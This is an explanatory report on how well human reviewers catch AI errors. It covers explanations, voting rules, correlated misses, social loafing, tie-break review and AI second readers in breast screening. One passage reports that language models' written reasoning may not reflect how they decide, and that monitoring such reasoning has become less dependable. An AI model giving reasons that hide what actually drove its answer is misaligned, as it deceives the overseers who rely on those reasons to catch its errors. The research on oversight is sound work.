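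The experiments measured how far people moved from a bad prediction, not how many of them caught it. The participants were also laypeople doing a single kind of task for a few dollars at most. But the researchers themselves used the internals to find the model's weak spot. They looked at the value per bathroom, then chose apartments that would exploit it. An auditor with time to search for weaknesses can benefit from seeing the internals, even though they distract a person pricing one apartment after another.

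### Explanations in newer studies

Reviewers who get more than a bare answer usually get an explanation, such as a list of important factors or a few sentences of reasons. EDPS warns that explanations typically clarify how a system handles routine cases but may give users false confidence in unusual ones, where oversight matters most. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when they received wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations.

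*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's overall answer. The others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or a written explanation, or both.

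| Display | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44% | 32% | 62% |
| Answer and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 40% | 28% | 64% |
| Separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 35% | 23% | 67% |

People with the fullest display made more correct decisions because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. They were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. The catch rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 12 percentage points with the plainest display and by 13 with the fullest. Accepting every answer would have made 75% of decisions correct, more than any group achieved, but would have caught none of the AI's errors.

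Explanations had no detectable effect on the catch rate, which was 40.0% without them and 37.7% with them. The separate verdicts lowered it from 41.9% to 35.8%. People accepted more advice when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement didn't indicate accuracy. People didn't become more careful when the verdicts conflicted.

Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier research with similar results, including a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance but explanations didn't improve it further. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), however, describes contrasting results for different styles of explanation, including one study in which explanations based on the model's input features tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance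 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people given explanations recovered from wrong predictions least often in one task and most often in another, though the differences in the first task weren't statistically significant.

Some people are also hard to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help switched to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. That figure rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the wrong answer. The features that made people trust an explanation also differed from those that predicted a correct answer, so the 1.7% figure doesn't show that the teams judged the explanations well.

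An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it. A reviewer can compare "income too low, see payslip" with the payslip, but "high risk based on overall profile" gives them nothing to look up. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without new experiments, recommends that systems show the exact passages they used, separate evidence from inference and display sources that conflict. It also warns that citations can make a conclusion seem authoritative when the cited text doesn't support it, so someone still has to open the document.

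### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not fully record how the model reached its decision. The model produces the reasoning in the same way as the answer, through internal computations that the text may not describe. The written steps can influence the answer while other influences go unmentioned. Models also learn from huge amounts of human writing, which trains them to produce reasons that sound right. Casper and colleagues note that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to be faithful to their actual reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring such reasoning had become less dependable for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

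Reviewers can partly check a system's stated reasons by altering its inputs. If the lender's system refused the applicant in district A and the stated reason was her £6,000 debt, the reviewer can remove the debt and resubmit the file. If the system still refuses her, the debt alone didn't decide the case. If changing only the postcode in the original file leads to approval, the postcode affected the decision and the explanation left it out.

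## When do more reviewers catch more errors?

More reviewers catch more errors when they miss different ones and a single objection is enough to stop a decision. If they all miss the same errors, a second reviewer adds little. If both must object to stop a decision, two people can catch fewer errors than one. Reviewers may also be less careful when they know a colleague is doing the same check.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

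The classic argument for asking several people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An odd number of people, $n$, vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability $p$ of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

When each person's probability $p$ of being right is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three people, 68% with five and 98% with 101. When $p$ is below one half, the majority's probability of being right falls toward 0 as the group grows.

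The theorem therefore has two conditions, better-than-chance judgement and independence. Independence means that knowing one person got a case wrong doesn't help predict whether the others did. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, states the second condition more loosely, requiring only that errors not be highly correlated.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a reviewer judges better than chance. If 200 of an AI's 10,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time and catches no errors. A majority vote catches more errors than one reviewer and wrongly flags fewer correct decisions only if each reviewer flags more than half of the wrong decisions (60%, for example) and fewer than half of the correct ones. But reviewers probably object less readily when errors are rare. In the earlier signal-detection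 example, the catch rate fell to 17% when 2% of decisions were wrong. A majority of three such reviewers would catch only about 8% of the errors, and a majority of five even fewer. If an objection from either of two such reviewers were enough, they would catch 31%.

### Three rules for combining flags

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones. We now add equally good reviewers and assume for the moment that everyone's errors are independent.

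If either of two reviewers may flag a decision, an error gets through only when both miss it, which happens $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. If both must flag it, they catch an error only when both notice, or $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time. A majority of three catches

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$$

The same arithmetic with 10% in place of 60% gives the false alarms.

| Rule | Errors caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Share of flags that are right |
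|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| Either of two may flag | 168 | 1,862 | 8% |
| Both of two must flag | 72 | 98 | 42% |
| Majority of three must flag | about 130 | about 274 | 32% |

The majority of three catches slightly more errors than one reviewer and raises less than a third as many false alarms, but it still misses 70 errors. Leaving wages aside, it is the best of the three group rules if a missed error is between about 3 and 41 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 41, it is better to flag a decision when either of two reviewers objects, and below 3, only when both do. A missed cancer is plausibly worse than 41 unnecessary second looks at healthy scans, but missing a wrongly issued parking fine is probably not worse than 41 unnecessary checks of correct fines.

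A rule that "two people must agree" could mean either of the two-person rules. It could require both people to approve the AI's decision before it takes effect, so that either can stop it, as with the EU's requirement that two people confirm certain biometric matches. Or it could require both to object before they can overturn the decision, so that one objection is not enough. The reviewers in this example catch 168 errors under the first rule and 72 under the second.

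### Errors that every reviewer misses

Reviewers who read the same file, have the same training and follow the same guidance will tend to miss the same things. Suppose that 60 of the 200 errors are invisible to everyone, perhaps because the decisive document never reached the file. Each reviewer still catches 120 errors, but all of them are among the 140 visible ones, so the catch rate for visible errors is 120/140, or about 86%. If the reviewers' remaining misses are independent, two of them catch

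$$140 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^2\right) \approx 137$$

If the two reviewers' mistakes had been independent, they would have caught 168 errors. But even a third reviewer only brings the total to just under 140, and adding more reviewers can't raise it above 140.

To see this limit, an organisation has to compare which errors its reviewers missed, because each reviewer catches 60% of the errors whether or not the group shares a blind spot. Two reviewers who check the same 200 seeded errors will both miss about 32 of the same errors if they are independent, and about 63 if they share the blind spot.

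When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the loss is greatest under the rule expected to catch the most, which lets any one reviewer flag a decision. If two reviewers must both flag it, they catch 103 errors, up from 72, because they more often notice the same ones. A majority of three catches 132, almost the same as before. Overlap among false alarms can save work. If two reviewers wrongly suspected exactly the same correct decisions, letting either of them flag would produce 980 false alarms instead of 1,862.

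Unanimous approval can become less reassuring as more people give it. Suppose that the reviewers all miss the same 60 errors but raise false alarms independently. With two reviewers, about 0.8% of the decisions that neither flags are wrong. With twenty, most correct decisions draw at least one false alarm, leaving about 1,190 correct decisions and the 60 missed errors unflagged. Almost 5% of the unanimously approved decisions are then wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions before any review.

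### How many objections should stop a decision?

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, offer a more general model. It concerns committees of AI agents, not people, but its mathematics applies to any voters with overlapping errors. Each agent votes to approve or reject a proposal, and the committee accepts the proposal if at least $k$ of its $n$ members approve. Agent $i$ forms a score

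$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\, W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \varepsilon_i$$

and approves if the score falls below a cutoff. $W$ is the part of the judgement that all members share, $\varepsilon_i$ is the agent's own part, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members' scores. At $\rho = 0$ they err independently. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the whole committee behaves like a single member whatever the voting rule.

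A larger committee averages out the individual parts but not the shared part. If each member is right with probability $p$, which must be above one half, the error rate of an ever-larger majority approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. For members who are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An infinitely large committee would therefore remove less than a third of a single member's 20% error rate. For reviewers who each catch 60% of errors, the same correlation would hold even an infinite majority to a catch rate of about 63%.

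A correlation of 0.6 between votes is realistic for language models. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks, which included checking claims against evidence and deciding whether programs were correct. Votes from open-weight models of different families had average correlations of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Taking the majority vote from three runs of the same model gained almost nothing, because the three votes were usually the same. Human reviewers' votes could be more or less correlated.

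The best threshold depends on costs and on how common bad proposals are. Li and Hai combine the two in one number:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{share of bad proposals} \times \text{cost of accepting one}}{\text{share of good proposals} \times \text{cost of rejecting one}}$$

As $\kappa$ rises, the committee should require more approvals, so that fewer objections can stop a proposal. In the example with 2% errors, $\kappa$ equals 1 when a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

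Li and Hai estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half of the items, then tested their chosen thresholds on the other half. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25, where lower is better. Choosing the threshold according to how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account reduced it further, to 50.77. Over four fifths of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, which an organisation can do without measuring how far its reviewers' errors overlap.

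### Novices reading CT scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors among people. At a large teaching hospital in China, 576 medical trainees who were new to radiological diagnosis learned to tell malignant from benign growths on lung CT scans. They attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then classified 30 scans, half of them malignant.

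The first study randomly assigned 336 trainees to four groups. One group had an AI's help in the workshop, one while classifying the scans, one both times and one not at all. The AI outlined the growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measurements, such as volume. It was correct on 25 of the 30 scans, and the trainees knew it could be wrong.

The second study had 240 trainees in three groups. One group had the AI only for the first 15 scans. Another saw a simpler display in the workshop, with only the growth and the probability of cancer, and then worked unaided. The third group had no AI. The study's results cover only the last 15 scans, which everyone read without help.

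He and colleagues then simulated committees. They took every possible trio within a group, which comes to 95,284 trios for each group in the first study, and counted the majority among answers that the three had already given. The members never met or talked. For each trio, He and colleagues also calculated how accurate the majority would be if the members' errors were independent. If the three members are right with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and $q_i = 1 - p_i$, this benchmark is

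$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2q_3 + p_1q_2p_3 + q_1p_2p_3$$

The gap between the benchmark and the real majority shows how much accuracy the committee loses to shared errors.

| When trainees had AI help | One person | Majority of three | Independence benchmark | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First study, 30 scans** | | | | |
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
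| While classifying only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| **Second study, last 15 scans** | | | | |
| Never | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 |
| First 15 scans only | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 |
| Workshop only, simpler display | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 |

The majority beat the average individual in every group. But for trainees in the first study who never had the AI, the gain was only 2.7 points, compared with the 7.8 expected if their errors were independent. The trainees had worked separately, but that doesn't make errors independent, because some scans are harder than others. The hospital's panel had chosen ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ones. The 7.8-point figure assumes that each person is equally likely to misread any scan.

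When trainees had the AI while classifying, the majority's accuracy was 2.3 points below the benchmark of 92.6%, less than half the gap without AI help. This is surprising because people with the same adviser might be expected to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI forecasting, raises this concern about a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. If every trainee had copied the AI, they would all have been wrong about the same five scans, and the majority would have been right 83.3% of the time, 9.3 points below the benchmark.

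The trainees didn't just copy the AI's answers. Those who had the AI only while classifying rejected 67% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones. Those who had also trained with it rejected about as many of its wrong answers (66%) but only 16% of its right ones.

He and colleagues suggest that trainees who compared the AI's reading with their own, scan by scan, each refined their own way of judging, while the AI-assisted workshop led everyone to approach cases similarly. This remains a guess, because the experiments didn't measure what the trainees were thinking. The AI may have corrected them on the scans most would have misread, leaving more scattered mistakes. Still, the smaller gap in the second study persisted after the trainees lost the AI, which suggests they had learned something from it.

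Trainees had fewer mistakes in common after the AI-assisted workshop, even though the gap was larger. When a trainee who had never had AI help misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 in the group had misread it too. The average was 41 after the workshop and 26 when trainees could use the AI during classification. The workshop made individuals more accurate, but the majority's answers improved less than they would have if the trainees' errors had been independent. A hospital that judged the workshop by individual scores would overestimate how much a second opinion adds.

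Accuracy alone also doesn't show that the majority of three missed more cancers when members had the AI's help during classification. It missed 22%, up from 18% without the AI, though it wrongly called only 13% of benign scans malignant, down from 42%. Misses fell, to 9%, only among committees whose members had the AI both times. Three people with the AI's help while classifying were 82.6% accurate, no better than the AI by itself.

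The reviewers were novices at one hospital using one AI system, and half of the scans they reviewed were malignant, far more than in routine screening. Experienced reviewers might share fewer errors, or more if they all trained the same way.

### Checking less because someone else is checking

The trainees in the simulated committees were not relying on one another to catch mistakes. Reviewers at work often know that a colleague will check the same case, so they may put in less effort, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

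In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested whether people check an automatic system less when they think someone else is checking it too. Their 36 participants, almost all students, supervised the system in a simulated chemical plant control room while doing two other tasks. They could verify each of its 144 decisions by opening two readings. Participants who thought they were solely responsible fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those who thought the person next to them was checking the same decisions fully checked an average of 85.

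Together, two partners checked 125 decisions, counting a decision only once if both checked it. The difference between 125 and 112 could be due to chance. Two people who each checked 112 decisions independently would have covered about 137, so reduced effort roughly halved the pair's expected gain. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also measured how many decisions people checked, not how many errors they caught, because the automatic system never made a mistake.

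*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the job and expected only the team's result to count each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so two partners together found no more than one person did. This loss largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and pairs then did better than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

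The harm from a 25% drop in catch rate depends on how good the reviewers were to begin with. If each reviewer's rate falls from 60% to 45%, two reviewers who miss errors independently still catch 70% of them when either may flag. If each rate falls from 90% to 67.5%, the two catch 89%, slightly less than the 90% that one reviewer working alone would catch. In the running example, a second reviewer would do net harm only if both catch rates fell below about 37%.

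A later study by Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found that people working in pairs don't always loaf. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs, and only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E. In the first experiment, partners inspected the same images one after the other without seeing each other's marks. They spent as long on each image as people working alone and individually found at least as many targets. Together, a pair found 6.38 of every 9 targets on average, while a person working alone found 3.58.

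Pairs caught 71% of the errors, compared with 40% for one person. Two people working independently, each with a 40% catch rate, would together catch about 64%, so shared errors or reduced effort did not bring the pairs below that level. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 across the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person.

In the second experiment, the second inspector could see marks supposedly made by the first. The marks were scripted, and for the first three quarters of the session they were all correct. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last quarter the marks stopped, as if the first inspector had become tired. Second inspectors then found 3.05 of the 9 targets and people working alone found 3.21, so a reliable partner had not made the second inspectors measurably worse. First inspectors knew that someone would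 see their marks and may have tried harder than people working alone, though that difference could be chance.

Workload may explain why these results differ from the control-room results. Cymek points out that participants in earlier experiments were doing several tasks at once, and those who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less. The inspectors' only task was to search for letters. A benefit official with other work waiting is probably more like the control-room operator than the inspector, but nobody has tested this directly.

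A machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Half of them received boards on which a robot had apparently marked the defects, missing only 5 of 96. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked without its marks. Both groups looked over almost the entire surface of every board, so a log of their activity wouldn't have shown the difference. An organisation that monitors only how long its reviewers spend on a case, or how many documents they open, could miss this kind of inattention, which seeded errors would reveal.

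### Voting or talking

Reviewers who discuss a case can catch errors that a vote would miss, because a vote doesn't include their reasons. If one of three reviewers notices that a payslip belongs to a different person, the other two can outvote her and the wrong decision stands. In a discussion, she could show them the payslip. Discussion can also expose an error that nobody could have found alone. One reviewer may know that an employer closed in March, while another has seen a June payslip from the same employer. Neither fact is suspicious by itself, so no way of counting separate votes would reveal the problem.

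Suppose that a reviewer who has found a real error can always convince the others. Three reviewers who each catch 60% of errors independently would then together catch 94%, or 187 of the 200, compared with about 130 by majority vote. But if mistaken objections were just as convincing, false alarms would rise from about 274 under majority vote to about 2,656. Discussion therefore works best when evidence such as a date or a signature can settle the disagreement, not when a reviewer only has a feeling that an applicant seems dishonest. If the others defer to the most senior person, the group catches 60% of errors, the same as one reviewer working alone.

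In experiments, social influence has made group judgements both better and worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research from 2018 in which one minute of small-group discussion was enough to improve on the combined judgements of people working independently. It also cites a 2019 finding that social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised on politically charged questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites research in which merely seeing other people's predictions made opinions more alike and the combined answer worse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* adds that social influence can amplify errors that people already share. These results may be compatible, because hearing a colleague's reasons is different from seeing only their answer. But most real discussions include both reasons and answers, and people often hear the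 answer first.

A single dissenter can reduce the pressure to agree with a group. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes experiments in which one person received advice from several AIs. When three AIs agreed, people switched to their answer more often and relied on it too much. One dissenting AI partly relieved that pressure but didn't necessarily make people's decisions more accurate. Human colleagues may not have the same effect, but a reviewer would probably find it harder to object after two others have approved.

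Confidence-weighted voting is a compromise that doesn't require members to meet. It gives more weight to votes from members who seem surer or more expert. This works only if the surer members are more often right, and confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Among the CT trainees who never had the AI, average confidence differed from accuracy by about 14 percentage points, compared with 6 points for those who had the AI both times.

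A group that prefers to talk can record each member's judgement before and after the discussion. The first record preserves the independent votes, and comparing it with the second shows how the discussion changed them. Members who switch from approval to objection after seeing a document have probably learned something. If members mostly drop their objections without new evidence, the group may be overlooking errors that one of them had already caught.

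## Should reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer?

Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, just as members of a group can vote before they talk. Overall accuracy tends to improve if a second person then settles disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. But this can let more of the AI's mistakes through, because two people must separately reject a wrong answer to overturn it. In breast-screening studies, the people who settle disagreements also dismiss some of the AI's correct warnings along with its false ones.

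### Who settles a disagreement

Most organisations use an AI as an adviser, so a person sees its answer and then decides. Some ask the person to commit to a judgement before seeing the answer, then let them revise it. In tie-break review, the person and the AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement.

Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may change little if the same reviewer also makes the final decision, and it brought no overall improvement in the heart-sound study. A second person making the final decision would have no earlier answer to defend.

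*Beyond AI advice*, by Julian Berger and colleagues, compared tie-break review with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tie-breaks using answers from people who had worked without AI. They paired these people in every possible way and used the second person's answer whenever the first person's differed from the AI's. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

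Tie-break review was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when the researchers pooled them. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% of cases for book reviews and in 49% for hotel reviews that might be fake. When the AI's answers came with explanations, tie-break review was still more accurate in eleven of 16 further comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all used the hotel reviews, where people on their own were right only 51% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers.

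### Worse when the AI is wrong

When the AI was right, tie-break review reached the right decision 10.4 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, tie-break review was right 11.89 points less often than people who saw the advice, and about 17 points less often than people who had no AI. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. On these figures, tie-break review would do better overall than showing people the advice as long as the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases.

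The difference arises in the third of cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

| | Went against a wrong AI answer | Went against a right AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who received advice | 80% | 66% |
| Tie-breakers | 47% | 29% |

For an organisation that wants its reviewers to catch faults, the 80% is weak evidence for choosing advice. People who received advice mostly kept their own answer whether the AI was right or wrong. They caught more wrong answers than tie-breakers mainly because they gave way less often, and they also turned down two thirds of the right answers that would have corrected them. They went against wrong answers 14 percentage points more often than right ones, compared with 18 points for tie-breakers, so neither group was good at telling the two apart.

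The experiments' design may explain some of this stubbornness. In three of the datasets, people answered, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. In three others, clinicians diagnosed cases alone and later diagnosed the same cases with the AI's help. The 80% figure therefore largely describes people who had already formed an opinion. A benefits official who sees the AI's verdict before opening the file might reject fewer of its wrong answers.

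### The arithmetic of a tie-break

Suppose that each person is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $m$, and that their errors are independent. Tie-break review can reach the right decision if the first person and the AI are both right, if the AI is wrong but both people are right, or if the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. Adding the three probabilities gives

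$$\text{accuracy} = hm + h(1-m)h + (1-h)mh$$

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, this comes to

$$0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826$$

or about 83%. When the AI is wrong, only the middle route remains, and both people have to be right. The probability of that is $h^2 = 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

The table compares tie-break review with other arrangements under the same assumptions. The advice row uses the rates observed in *Beyond AI advice*, where people kept a right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time and gave up a wrong answer for right advice 34% of the time.

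| Arrangement | Right overall | Right when the AI is wrong | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80% | 0% | 0 |
| One person, no AI | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| One person with AI advice | 75% | 56% | 1 |
| Tie-break review | 83% | 49% | 1.38 |
| Majority of three people, no AI | 78% | 78% | 2.42 |

(The majority needs fewer than three people per case because the third votes only if the first two disagree.)

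Tie-break review has the best overall accuracy in the table, but it lets half of the AI's errors stand, the worst result of any arrangement that involves people. An organisation that chooses a procedure by overall accuracy may therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors.

The problem is worse when the AI is rarely wrong. Tie-break review works like the earlier rule that two reviewers must both object. In the running example, where the AI gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, it corrects 72 errors but reverses 98 correct decisions. That leaves 226 wrong decisions, 26 more than the AI made alone.

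Real tie-breakers probably catch less than the formula predicts, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. In the ten datasets, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. In 13% of all cases, it was wrong and the first person disagreed with it. If tie-breakers sided with that person 47% of the time, tie-break review overturned about a quarter of the AI's wrong answers. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the averages behind this estimate don't all weight cases the same way.

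*The hybrid confirmation tree*, an earlier paper from the same group, compared tie-break review with a majority vote of three people on six datasets. Tie-break review was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than either on all six, so average accuracy alone would favour removing the people. The reasons for keeping them are accountability and the cases where the AI is wrong, and average accuracy measures both poorly.

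### Changing who breaks the tie, and when

A more skilled tie-breaker makes the review more accurate. In the example above, if the tie-breaker is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, the review catches 63% of the AI's errors instead of 49%, and overall accuracy rises to 90%. *Beyond AI advice* found a similar effect when it sorted people into thirds by how well they did without AI. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the weakest third were 17 points more accurate than with AI advice, and the top third were 5.6 points more accurate. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, all three groups were 1 to 3 points less accurate than with AI advice. It therefore makes sense to keep senior staff for the second position, where they see only the disputed cases.

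Even a perfect tie-breaker would catch only 70% of the errors in the example, though. In the other 30%, the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, so the case never reaches the tie-breaker.

Organisations can also change the threshold at which the AI flags a case, since most such systems produce a probability that has to be turned into a yes or no. *The hybrid confirmation tree* shows what happens at the extremes. If the AI flags every scan as suspicious, two people must clear a scan before it passes, and one person's suspicion is enough for a recall. If it flags none, two people must be suspicious before the patient is recalled. Between these extremes, a hospital that fears missed cancers can choose a low threshold, so that most of the AI's mistakes are false alarms, and rely on people to catch those, though more scans will then need a second look.

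A third option is to pause the case and gather more information when the first person and the AI disagree, instead of asking for another opinion on the same file. In the example, the first person disagrees with the AI in 38% of cases, which include 70% of its errors. Tie-break review misses errors that make up 21 of those 70 percentage points, because the tie-breaker has the same information and makes the same kinds of mistake. A phone call to the applicant's employer might settle a case that another reading of the file couldn't.

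### An AI as the second reader

Breast screening is the best practical example of this, because many programmes already have two people read each mammogram. In the British programme, some centres use arbitration only when the readers disagree, and others use it for every recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when an AI replaces the second reader. They collected past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and excluded 4,398 women, nearly all because the AI couldn't handle their scans. For the rest, they compared the two original human readers with the original first reader plus an AI made by Google, which employs several of the authors. Then 22 screening readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arrangements.

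The pairs first looked at the current scan and any earlier one, then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's notes together before deciding. This is realistic, but the simulations used independent tie-breakers.

Sensitivity here means the share of women with cancer whom the process would recall, and specificity means the share of women without cancer whom it would not recall. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, including those nobody had found at the time. "Before arbitration" means a recall by either reader counts.

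| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Found between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

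(The 100% is true by construction, since these are the cancers that the original readers had found.)

In the study's main test, the person and the AI did about as well as two people after arbitration. But arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in finding cancers that would otherwise surface months or years later. Before arbitration, the person and the AI found about a third of these cancers, more than twice the share that two people found. Afterwards, the difference was about three percentage points.

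Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, though their counts seem to give a fall nearer 34% on that assumption. The work also shifts from routine reading to the harder job of settling disputes, and some centres may not have enough senior staff for that.

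### The 93 dismissed cancers

The AI correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the pairs then decided not to recall. The original screening had found only 13 of these cancers. The other 80 came to light later, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next one. They may have been tiny or barely visible when the women had their scans, so the decisions not to recall those women were not necessarily failures of human review.

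In many cases the AI was also right for the wrong reason. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of those women, the AI marked only other places. A pair who saw healthy tissue in the marked places was right about those places, although the woman did have cancer. For another 20, the AI marked the cancer but also marked places without cancer, which may have distracted the pair or made the AI look unreliable. It marked the cancer and nothing else for only 24.

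Earlier scans may have misled the pairs too. Three quarters of the dismissed cases had a previous mammogram, compared with about half of all cases the pairs arbitrated in the AI arm. If a spot looked the same three years ago, a reader has some reason to think it harmless. The pairs also knew that the AI doesn't compare scans, which gave them another reason to discount its result.

The pairs reviewed 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged for recall, and correctly overruled it for 2,307 (74%). By the definitions used earlier for reviewers, that is a good catch rate for one kind of AI error. If the pairs had accepted every AI recall they dismissed, they would have called back the 93 women with cancer, but also about 25 healthy women for each of them. Among the women they did recall in the AI arm, about four were healthy for each one with cancer.

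Still, the pairs seem to have been hardly able to tell the AI's early warnings from its false alarms. The AI had recalled 27% of the women whose cancers appeared between screenings and 29% of those whose cancers appeared at the next one, about 105 women in all. The pairs dismissed 80 of them, or roughly 76%, almost the same as the 74% they dismissed among healthy women the AI had recalled. They did far better with cancers that people could see, dismissing only 13 of the roughly 330 that both the AI and the original screening had flagged. Human review of this kind seems to work well when reviewers can check the AI's claim against the image, but they have little to go on except the AI's track record when it responds to something people can't see.

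Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence score for each AI mark, reducing stray marks and telling readers how cases turned out. Confidence scores might help if they are accurate. Telling readers the outcomes seems more promising, because only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and a reader who never learns about the later cancers cannot discover that some dismissals were mistakes.

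### When readers know that the other reader is an AI

Reviewers might treat the same mark on an image differently depending on who made it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four radiologists, who each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader's marks were already on the images. The study randomized whether those marks came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which.

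Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they didn't. The paper's abstract attributes the rise to learning that the first reader was an AI. But the figures appear to combine results for AI and human first readers, so they show that knowing the source helped without isolating the effect of knowing it was an AI. They also appear to be shares of all readings, including those with no error to correct, rather than shares of errors caught.

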